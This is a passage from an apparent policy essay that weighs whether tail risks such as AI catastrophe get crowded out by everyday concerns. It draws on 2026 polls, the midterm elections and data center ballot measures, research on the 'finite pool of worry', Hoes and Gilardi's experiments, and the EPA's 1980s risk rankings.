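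The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Because the statement is conditional, a person who expects companies to install proper safeguards could agree with it and still expect no harm.

Researchers can check for agreement bias by asking people about the opposite claim. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from October 2022 in which 71% disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". Agreement bias would have lowered that figure, so support for regulation doesn't depend on that bias. This test gives much weaker evidence of opposition to AI itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed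 that humanity should not have the power to create it. Respondents were more evenly split on a claim that favoured AI, with 35.6% agreeing that it would be irresponsible not to create it, given the potential benefits.

### What rules people support

Most Americans support regulating AI, according to 2026 polls. Quinnipiac found that 91% of adults think it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who think it very important. It also found that 86% support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, while 9% oppose it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put staying at the forefront first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found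 that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI.

The trade-off in these questions is an easy one, because slower development is a benefit to the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept independent standards if they meant higher prices, fewer new medicines or a Chinese lead in military AI. Support might stay at 86%, but the existing questions can't show whether it would.

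The AP-NORC poll let people rate each policy aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same proportion want it to prioritise protecting workers. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Human control therefore matters more to people than these two common arguments for speed, but the ratings don't show whether they would fund human control or worker protection first.

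Support for a halt is weaker than support for rules. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The CBS News poll also found that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred to pause because AI is already "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue because of its benefits. If Politico had offered a slowdown as a third choice, some of the 48% would probably have chosen it.

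In April 2023, YouGov tested whether arguments change support for a six-month pause in some AI development by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of a question. With no arguments, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% when the question mentioned the open letter and the fears it raised, and 60% when it added the critics' reply that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened valuable research. About 330 people saw each version, too few to detect a small effect, but the critics' argument clearly did not cause support to collapse. The version that mentioned only the letter had 69% support in the larger survey a few days earlier, so the timing, or the alarming question before it, may have affected support more than the arguments did.

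People are also unsure whom to trust with the rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. This distrust may partly explain the appeal of standards that are independent of the companies.

People may support these rules for reasons other than fear of extinction, since the same safety standards could protect children from harmful chatbots or make fraud harder. The worry about people using AI to harm humanity also covers a wide range of harms, from propaganda to an engineered virus. The 52% to 33% split suggests that if the public set the agenda for AI safety research, it would put more money into preventing misuse than into keeping autonomous systems under control. Either problem could lead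 to a catastrophe, and some specialists would also give priority to misuse.

### Do worried people think the risk is small?

The crowding-out objection is about improbable dangers, so it matters how likely worried people think the worst outcome is. In the Politico poll, 17% of adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. By The Argument's measure, about a quarter of voters think extinction from AI is at least likely. These people worry about extinction as they would about any harm they expect, so their concern is not evidence that the public attends to low-probability catastrophic risks.

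If 73% are concerned about AI and 27% think extinction is likely, then at least 46% are concerned without thinking extinction likely, even if everyone in the 27% is also concerned. This group is more informative than the 27% because it is larger. The estimate is rough because the 73% comes from adults surveyed in September, while the 27% comes from registered voters surveyed in early summer, before the warnings. More people may have come to think extinction likely in between. Still, the figures suggest that a large part of the public worries about AI without expecting it to end humanity.

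It remains unclear how improbable people think extinction from AI is. "Not likely" could mean 40% or one in a million, and "moderate risk" is hardly more precise. In YouGov's 2023 survey, the share of people concerned about AI almost equaled the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, so the two groups may have been mostly the same people. Researchers could test this better by asking each person for the percentage chance of extinction over a fixed period, then measuring concern among those who answered below 1%. If most of them were still concerned, that would be evidence against the objection's first premise, at least for AI.

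The length of the period also matters. The median estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey, a chance of about 15% by 2100, is about 0.2% a year if spread evenly over 75 years. That is only twice the yearly chance of the invented harm B and well within the definition of a tail risk, though 15% sounds far too high for one. A person who would dismiss 0.2% might take 15% seriously, so organisers of a public process could affect how much attention the same danger gets by choosing to state its chance per year or per century.

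Whatever probability people have in mind, they would include AI in a list of dangers they helped write in 2026 if someone raised the subject. It is less certain that they would rank it near the top, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

People who worry about AI because they think the risk is high might also stop worrying if their estimates fell, as participants' estimates did in Coleman and colleagues' training experiment. For example, some members of an assembly who arrived believing that the risk from AI was 50% might stop worrying after expert witnesses put it at 1%.

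However, people more familiar with AI seem to worry more. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge instead of relying on self-reports, and found that high scorers were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop very advanced AI.

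Age may explain some of this pattern, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger adults probably use AI more. Worried people may also read more about AI. If knowledge does increase concern, an assembly that spent several weekends learning about AI could end up more worried than the public it came from, even if its members lowered their most extreme estimates. In that case, online polls would also overstate the public's concern somewhat, because people who sign up for online surveys are probably more familiar with AI than people who don't.

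## Does concern about AI hold up against everyday problems?

When pollsters ask about it, most American adults say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But a person can be very concerned about AI, rent and the war with Iran at once, and an issue is salient only if the person brings it up, or votes on it, without a reminder.

In ordinary politics, legislators have limited time and staff, so they tend to work on the problems that voters, donors and journalists keep raising. Someone who would tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about AI, but never writes to a legislator or changes their vote because of it, puts no pressure on anyone. The crowding-out objection could therefore hold for AI even though most people fear it.

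### What people name as priorities

In December 2025, the Associated Press and NORC asked 1,146 American adults to list, in their own words, up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) gives the ten most common answers. Immigration came first with 44%, followed by the economy in general (22%), health care reform (21%) and the cost of living (18%). Taxes came tenth with 13%. AI is not among the ten, and the brief mentions it only as the software used to sort the answers.

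People could each give five answers, so they didn't have to leave out immigration or health care to mention AI. About half of American adults had been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, so most of them must have either not thought of it or had five bigger concerns.

Answers to open-ended questions can change quickly. In one year, the share of people who named abortion or women's rights fell from 16% to 4%, and the share who named the environment or climate fell from 21% to 12%, although climate change had not become less dangerous. Still, 12% is a sizeable share for a subject that includes a possible catastrophe, and 22% of Democrats named it. Although some of these people were probably thinking of problems like polluted rivers rather than climate change, the result suggests that people will name a potentially catastrophic danger unprompted if they already know its milder effects.

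AI was much more prominent by October 2026, but everyday problems and the Iran war still came first in polls about the midterm elections. Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war were voters' top priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Pew asked registered voters to rate issues separately, and 84% called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (reported in EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

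AI did worst when people could name only one issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, collected several such results. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer freely, 22% named the economy as the most important issue for their vote, while less than 0.5% named AI or data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. The table compares these figures with other results from 2026.

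| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Adults, September | 73% |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | Voters, November exit poll | 56% |
| AI is one of the two most important issues | Registered voters, May–June | 6% |
| AI is the most important problem facing the country | Voters, October | 3% |
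| AI or data centers are the most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Voters, October | Under 0.5% |

The polls covered different people at different times, but a gap this large must come mainly from differences in the questions. The first two polls let people express concern about AI without weighing it against other issues, which the last three required.

Voters may still want the government to act on an issue that few of them name as the most important. AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, yet governments still fund police and schools. But police forces and schools already have budgets, and staff who would protest if they lost them. A new programme to prevent a catastrophe must first secure funding, so low salience is probably a bigger obstacle for it.

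### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. The 56% figure in the table comes from an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy. A voter can have several major reasons for one vote, so this figure is compatible with the tiny shares who had named AI as their top issue a few days earlier. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, notes that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The Patriot Post, a conservative site, reported the share for corruption in *90% of Voters in Exit Polls Cited ‘Corruption’* (2026). AI could therefore have mattered to most voters but decided the votes of very few.

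The 56% may not mainly reflect concern about AI. Gage and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the factor as "AI and data centers", but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as "AI data centers", meaning the buildings. Both articles also report that a majority considered it a major factor. Someone who blamed a new data center for a higher electricity bill could have answered that way without having any view on whether AI might endanger humanity.

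Opposition to data centers often did not change people's votes. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so other things evidently mattered more to them. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. These views are closer than they seem because AI had become part of other issues. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think it touched on voters'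 worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy. A voter angry about electricity bills may blame data centers and the president equally, and exit polls can't show which of the two decided the vote.

The Democrats would very probably have done well without AI. In Pew's survey a month before the election, Trump's approval had fallen to 30%, and 44% of registered voters saw their vote as a vote against him (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

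Campaigns did think the subject could win votes. Hashim and colleagues report that in almost half of the key battleground races, the Democratic Party's House campaign committee suggested messages that mentioned AI and data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had taken hard-line positions against data centers in their campaigns.

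Yet Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that campaigns used these ads most in districts that were hard for Democrats to win. If Reason's explanation is right, a position can become so popular that it stops affecting who wins, though it may still affect what the winners do.

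### Votes on data centers

In some places, voters decided directly on local data center measures, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or zoning limits. Gage and Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, count 41 measures and one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason magazine counts two defeats for opponents of data centers. A consulting firm found that 38 of 44 restrictions passed, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *Data-Center Foes Take Congress; 40% of Capacity in Pause States* (2026). Depending on the count, opponents succeeded 86% to 98% of the time. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, and voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city's charter.

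A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others. A resident of Ohio could vote to keep out a data center and then choose a member of Congress because of food prices. A few people have to care enough to get a measure on the ballot, but it then needs only a majority who prefer it, even if nobody considers it the most important issue. The places that voted were not a random sample, since opponents are more likely to organise where a company plans to build. But nearly 80% of voters in the NBC exit poll opposed a data center in their own neighbourhood.

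Their reasons were mostly local and visible. Reason identifies higher electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centers, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that candidates also complained about land, water and how few jobs the centers create. None of these is a tail risk. These concerns also became prominent very quickly, and Reason describes data centers as practically a non-issue a year earlier. Only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll called AI data centers the country's most important issue, but Reason suggests that nobody would have given that answer in 2024.

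### The record of candidates backed by safety groups

Groups that favour stricter rules for AI also appeared to do well. Much of the money came from super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, including $44.4 million by those that wanted stricter rules. The main industry-backed network, Leading the Future, entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. Two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed candidates in eleven contests by Gage's count, and all of those candidates lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him.

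Nine of the ten people on those two lists were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the swing doesn't explain his defeat, but one race is too little to show what AI contributed.

The results of Public First, a network that backed candidates in both parties, help separate the effect of party from the effect of AI policy. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm $40 million. Gage names four Democrats the network supported, and all four won. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had won these races, the Republicans should have benefited from it too. The districts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but party seems to have mattered much more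 than AI policy.

Not all of these groups campaigned on catastrophe either. Public First's supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for its developers. Gage describes Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance as populists who think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. News reports often call both kinds of group "pro-safety", which makes the elections look more like a vote on severe risks than they were.

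### What the elections did for severe AI risks

On one interpretation, the midterms largely fit the crowding-out objection. People acted against a harm they could see from the road or on a bill, while extinction hardly featured. There were exceptions, such as a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. But the Democratic campaign committee focused its messages on Republicans who had voted for tax breaks for data centers.

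On another interpretation, anger about data centers helped efforts to reduce tail risks by bringing in a Congress more willing to regulate AI. The clearest support comes from Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts. In summer 2026, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for developers of the most advanced AI. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) now proposes a stronger version. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific changes or pause its models.

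Trahan cites the local measures and the exit polls as evidence that voters want such rules. This evidence is weak, because someone who votes against a data center next door has expressed no opinion on near-miss reports. The polls on safety standards are better evidence. But legislators act on what they believe voters want, so even a misreading of the results could lead to stronger laws on catastrophic risk.

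Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. When he wrote, Democrats seemed likely to have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. President Trump would also have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump more willing to do so, though he says nothing about Trump is certain.

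However, voters did not put severe AI risks on the agenda by themselves. The FRONTIER Act was already before a Republican Congress. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The same month, a White House task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The election probably raised the chance of a strong law on risks that officials in both parties were already considering.

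Crowding out could still happen after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Irwin and colleagues argue that Democrats will keep their majority only if their AI policies affect how voters feel in their daily lives. A law that lowers electricity bills can do that within two years, but a law that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 can't, because voters would most likely see no catastrophe either way. Trahan puts the bill on catastrophic risk first, but other winners may not, and Irwin and colleagues see little consensus among them.

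The limits on data centers might also reduce severe risks directly. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary halts could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. Less computing power could slow the development of more dangerous systems and leave more time to make them safe. But companies could build elsewhere, and the limits would not make existing models safer.

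The elections support the objection's first premise, that people favour action against visible harms, better than they support its conclusion. For AI, action against a visible harm may have made action against a rare one more likely. This depended on the same industry being responsible for both. Asteroid risk has no such link to an everyday problem like higher electricity bills, so people who want more money for asteroid defence can't count on a local grievance to help them.

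### How the counting rule can crowd out a tail risk

The way a public process counts answers can be enough to make it neglect a danger that most participants want to reduce. Suppose 100 citizens each divide 10 points among healthcare, the cost of living, crime and tail risks. Sixty give one point to tail risks, and 40 give none. Healthcare is the first choice of 50 citizens, the cost of living of 30 and crime of 20, so a count of first choices would show no support for tail risks.

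| How the organisers use the answers | What tail risks receive |
|---|---|
| Give the whole budget to the most common first choice | Nothing |
| Divide the budget in proportion to first choices | Nothing |
| Divide the budget in proportion to all points | 6% (60 of 1,000 points) |
| Ask whether tail risks should receive any money | A majority of 60 to 40, with the amount still to decide |

If the organisers counted only first choices, they might conclude that the public had no interest in tail risks, even though three in five citizens would pay to reduce them. The counting rule would then cause the crowding out, and dividing the budget in proportion to those choices wouldn't help.

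Polls that record only a single top issue lose the same information. AP-NORC's question, which allows five answers, keeps more of it but doesn't show how much weight people give to each. An election is more like a top-issue poll, because a voter with several concerns has only one vote in each race.

A small group of committed supporters can decide a close election if they are willing to switch candidates over their issue. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as a matter of "stitching together intense voters", whom Hashim and colleagues compare to people who vote only on guns or abortion. In another invented example, a candidate leads by 50,200 votes to 49,800. If 201 of the leader's supporters switch because of AI, the opponent wins by two votes. Those 201 people are only 0.2% of voters, too few to notice in a poll. Politicians who know that so few people can decide a race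 may pay attention to an issue that hardly anyone ranks first.

Dividing a budget by points can overstate how much citizens want to spend on tail risks. With 10 points each, the smallest amount above zero that a citizen can give is 10% of their share of the budget. Suppose the 60 citizens in the first example wanted to spend 2% on tail risks and rounded up to avoid giving nothing. With 100 points each, they would give two points apiece, or 120 of 10,000, and tail risks would receive 1.2% instead of 6%. People also tend to spread money too evenly, as Elga, Zhu and Griffiths found, so tail risks could attract some points just by being on the list.

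## Does worry about one danger reduce worry about another?

Citizens who divide 10 points among four problems have to take points from one to give more to another. The crowding-out objection assumes that attention is limited too, so the more people attend to an everyday harm, the less they attend to a rare catastrophe. A psychological version of this assumption is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others.

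The hypothesis draws on work by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with events and therefore generally prefer to spread them over time. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies climate risk, later applied this reasoning to concern about the environment. That was an extrapolation, because coping with two losses in one week is different from thinking about two hazards, but research by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh gave it some support. Their findings suggested that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this partly by doubting that the problem was real or severe.

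Even if individuals can worry about any number of things, newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public arenas such as the media have finite "carrying capacities", and that social problems compete for places in them. A problem also needs sustained drama to keep its place, and drama is hard to maintain around a danger that may produce no events for decades.

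A limit on total attention doesn't determine which problem gets less of it. Suppose a legislative committee has time for 40 hearings a year and holds four on AI, two of them about catastrophic risks. Voters then become angry about AI's effect on jobs, and the committee adds two hearings on that. If it drops two hearings on broadcasting to make room, it can still hold both hearings on catastrophic risks. But if the chair limits AI to four hearings, the two on jobs may well replace the two on catastrophic risks.

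### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test the crowding-out objection's premise that an urgent, visible harm can displace concern about a slower danger. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

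In June 2020, 55% of participants called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK's future, nearly equal shares chose each.

People talked about climate change much less, however. Evensen and colleagues found that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of location-tagged UK tweets in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064% over the following months. The school climate strikes of 2019 can't explain the whole decline, since even the lowest monthly share before the pandemic was higher than the highest after it began. Web searches fell too. They rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 but had dropped to new lows by the next summer, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

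The British survey asked people what they believed about climate change, but people can worry less about a problem while still believing it is serious. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry itself in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Weber, a leading proponent of the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper, which provides some of the best evidence against it. The paper concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

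An earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes data from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. This is a correlation, and a lost job or a month of bad news could have raised both. More news coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, but more of unemployment and the economy. Attention to one problem can therefore increase attention to others that people connect with it.

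*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed. It cites findings that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

Concern about climate change may also be unusually hard to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that since the 2008 recession it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Few people have thought about engineered pandemics or supervolcanoes long enough to have settled views, so concern about those dangers could be displaced as easily as concern about climate change apparently was in 2008.

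If people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry, another crisis can stop them from voting on the basis of a danger or naming it in an open-ended poll, even though they remain just as worried about it. That worry could still influence their answers in a citizens' assembly or a survey that reminded them of the danger.

### The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

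In debates about AI, critics usually make the opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and urged people to stop talking about it when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

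The best case for this charge concerns institutions more than individuals. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that institutions have limited attention as well as money, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. A few prominent warnings could therefore shift a whole public debate. Jecker and colleagues (2024) add that technology leaders have conflicts of interest when they lead discussions of the ethics of their own products. An executive may be more comfortable discussing a hypothetical future system than a discriminatory product already on sale. There is also some evidence that governments followed the warnings. At the UK's international AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

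### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the charge holds for individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

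One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various possible effects, how likely each effect was to happen within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it did. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the headlines had no effect. The p-values are corrected for testing many hypotheses, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance.

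| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
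| Capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Based on the third experiment's uncorrected results, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely, so if the headlines did distract people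 from immediate harms, the effect was small.

The increases for existential risk warrant some caution because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" each effect. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up several judgments, so they added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that people may just have judged existential risks less probable, which is compatible with caring a great deal about them. It also argues that the main finding is unsurprising, since learning a new reason to fear a technology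 seldom makes the other reasons seem weaker.

Surprisingly, participants gave existential risks and immediate harms roughly equal scores for impact. A ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much worse extinction would be than misinformation. But someone who really thought the two were equally bad, and extinction less likely, would have good reason to prioritize immediate harms.

The design has other limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the results don't show what months of coverage would do. They also didn't have to divide money or vote. Most had probably already seen warnings about extinction during 2023. If those warnings had displaced some concern about present harms, they would have done so in the control group too, and comparing that group with people who read five more headlines would not show the effect.

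### Laws, grants and coalitions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the question still open for funding, regulation and institutional agendas, where the evidence is less systematic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers one version of the distraction argument, in which warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which in turn distract from present harms. For this to be true, the warnings must have caused the investment, and the investment must have drawn effort away from present harms. The paper finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that the investment led to more concern about extinction.

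President Biden's executive order on AI, the main American policy of the period, doesn't fit the charge well either. It was issued in October 2023, after months of warnings about extinction, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Funding for work on present harms continued too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and in August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. These examples can't show what would have happened without the warnings, but they make a severe loss of attention or money unlikely.

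The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has withdrawn it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that the campaigns for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

Present harms and catastrophic risks may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI systems can make other existential risks worse through their effects on politics and society. For example, if automated misinformation made people distrust health officials, a country would find it harder to contain an engineered virus. A public that chose to spend money on fighting misinformation would then also reduce a tail risk without intending to, though addressing a present harm doesn't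 always have this effect.

### Whether present harms displace catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi's main result is that fear of catastrophe need not displace concern about present harms. The crowding-out objection is about the reverse effect, that concern about present harms will displace concern about catastrophe. This could happen even if Hoes and Gilardi are right. A reader replying to the commentary on their work made this point and asked for research on the reverse effect.

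No published experiment appears to have been designed to test whether worry about one AI danger reduces worry about another. Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to test this, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. The article's main text gives no estimate of how the reading affected those ratings, but the data are public, so other researchers could calculate one. The COVID-19 studies are the closest substitute, and they suggest that people would stop paying attention to a catastrophic risk more readily than they would stop worrying about it.

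The same reader suggested that the effect might be asymmetric, because halting the development of the most powerful AI would also delay many lesser harms, while making hiring software less biased would do nothing to prevent extinction. People who regard bias as the real problem might therefore draw money and talent away from research on catastrophic risks. Another reader thought that Hoes and Gilardi's result might hold only for people with a casual interest in AI, since committed members of each camp often dismiss the other. Yudkowsky, for example, has complained that small modern issues derailed efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

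Campaigners may also shift towards present harms because these attract more support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that their own message tests support this. If campaigners act on this, the public will hear less about extinction even though fear of it has not fallen. The shift might still help reduce catastrophic risks if it builds support for laws that cover them along with present harms, as anger about data centers may have done in the midterms.

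Concern about two dangers can rise together while one of them loses its share of a fixed budget, so an experiment that measured only concern would not settle how people would divide money. Suppose a citizen rates their concern about present harms at 6 and about extinction at 4, and divides a budget in proportion, so that extinction gets 40%. After a year of news about job losses, the ratings rise to 9 and 5. The citizen is now more worried about extinction than before, but gives it only about 36% of the same budget. To detect this effect, researchers would have to give some people information about present harms and then ask everyone to divide a fixed sum.

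## What happened when public opinion shaped priorities among risks?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its spending with the problems the public feared and those its experts considered most serious. The spending followed the public's concerns more closely than the experts'. Because the comparison used actual spending, it didn't depend on asking people to imagine a budget.

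### Hazardous waste, the ozone layer and climate change

In 1986, about 75 senior EPA staff began comparing the risks from 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and economic harm such as damage to materials. For many problems they had little data and relied on professional judgment. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. In the agency's magazine, EPA Journal (1987), team member Frederick Allen compared the results with opinion polls.

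William Reilly, who took over the agency in 1989, asked its outside scientific advisers to check the work. A committee of 39 experts criticised the methods but agreed with most of the conclusions. It published its own assessment as the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). The table shows where five problems stood on each list. The last column comes from a March 1990 poll reproduced in *Comparing perceptions of risk*.

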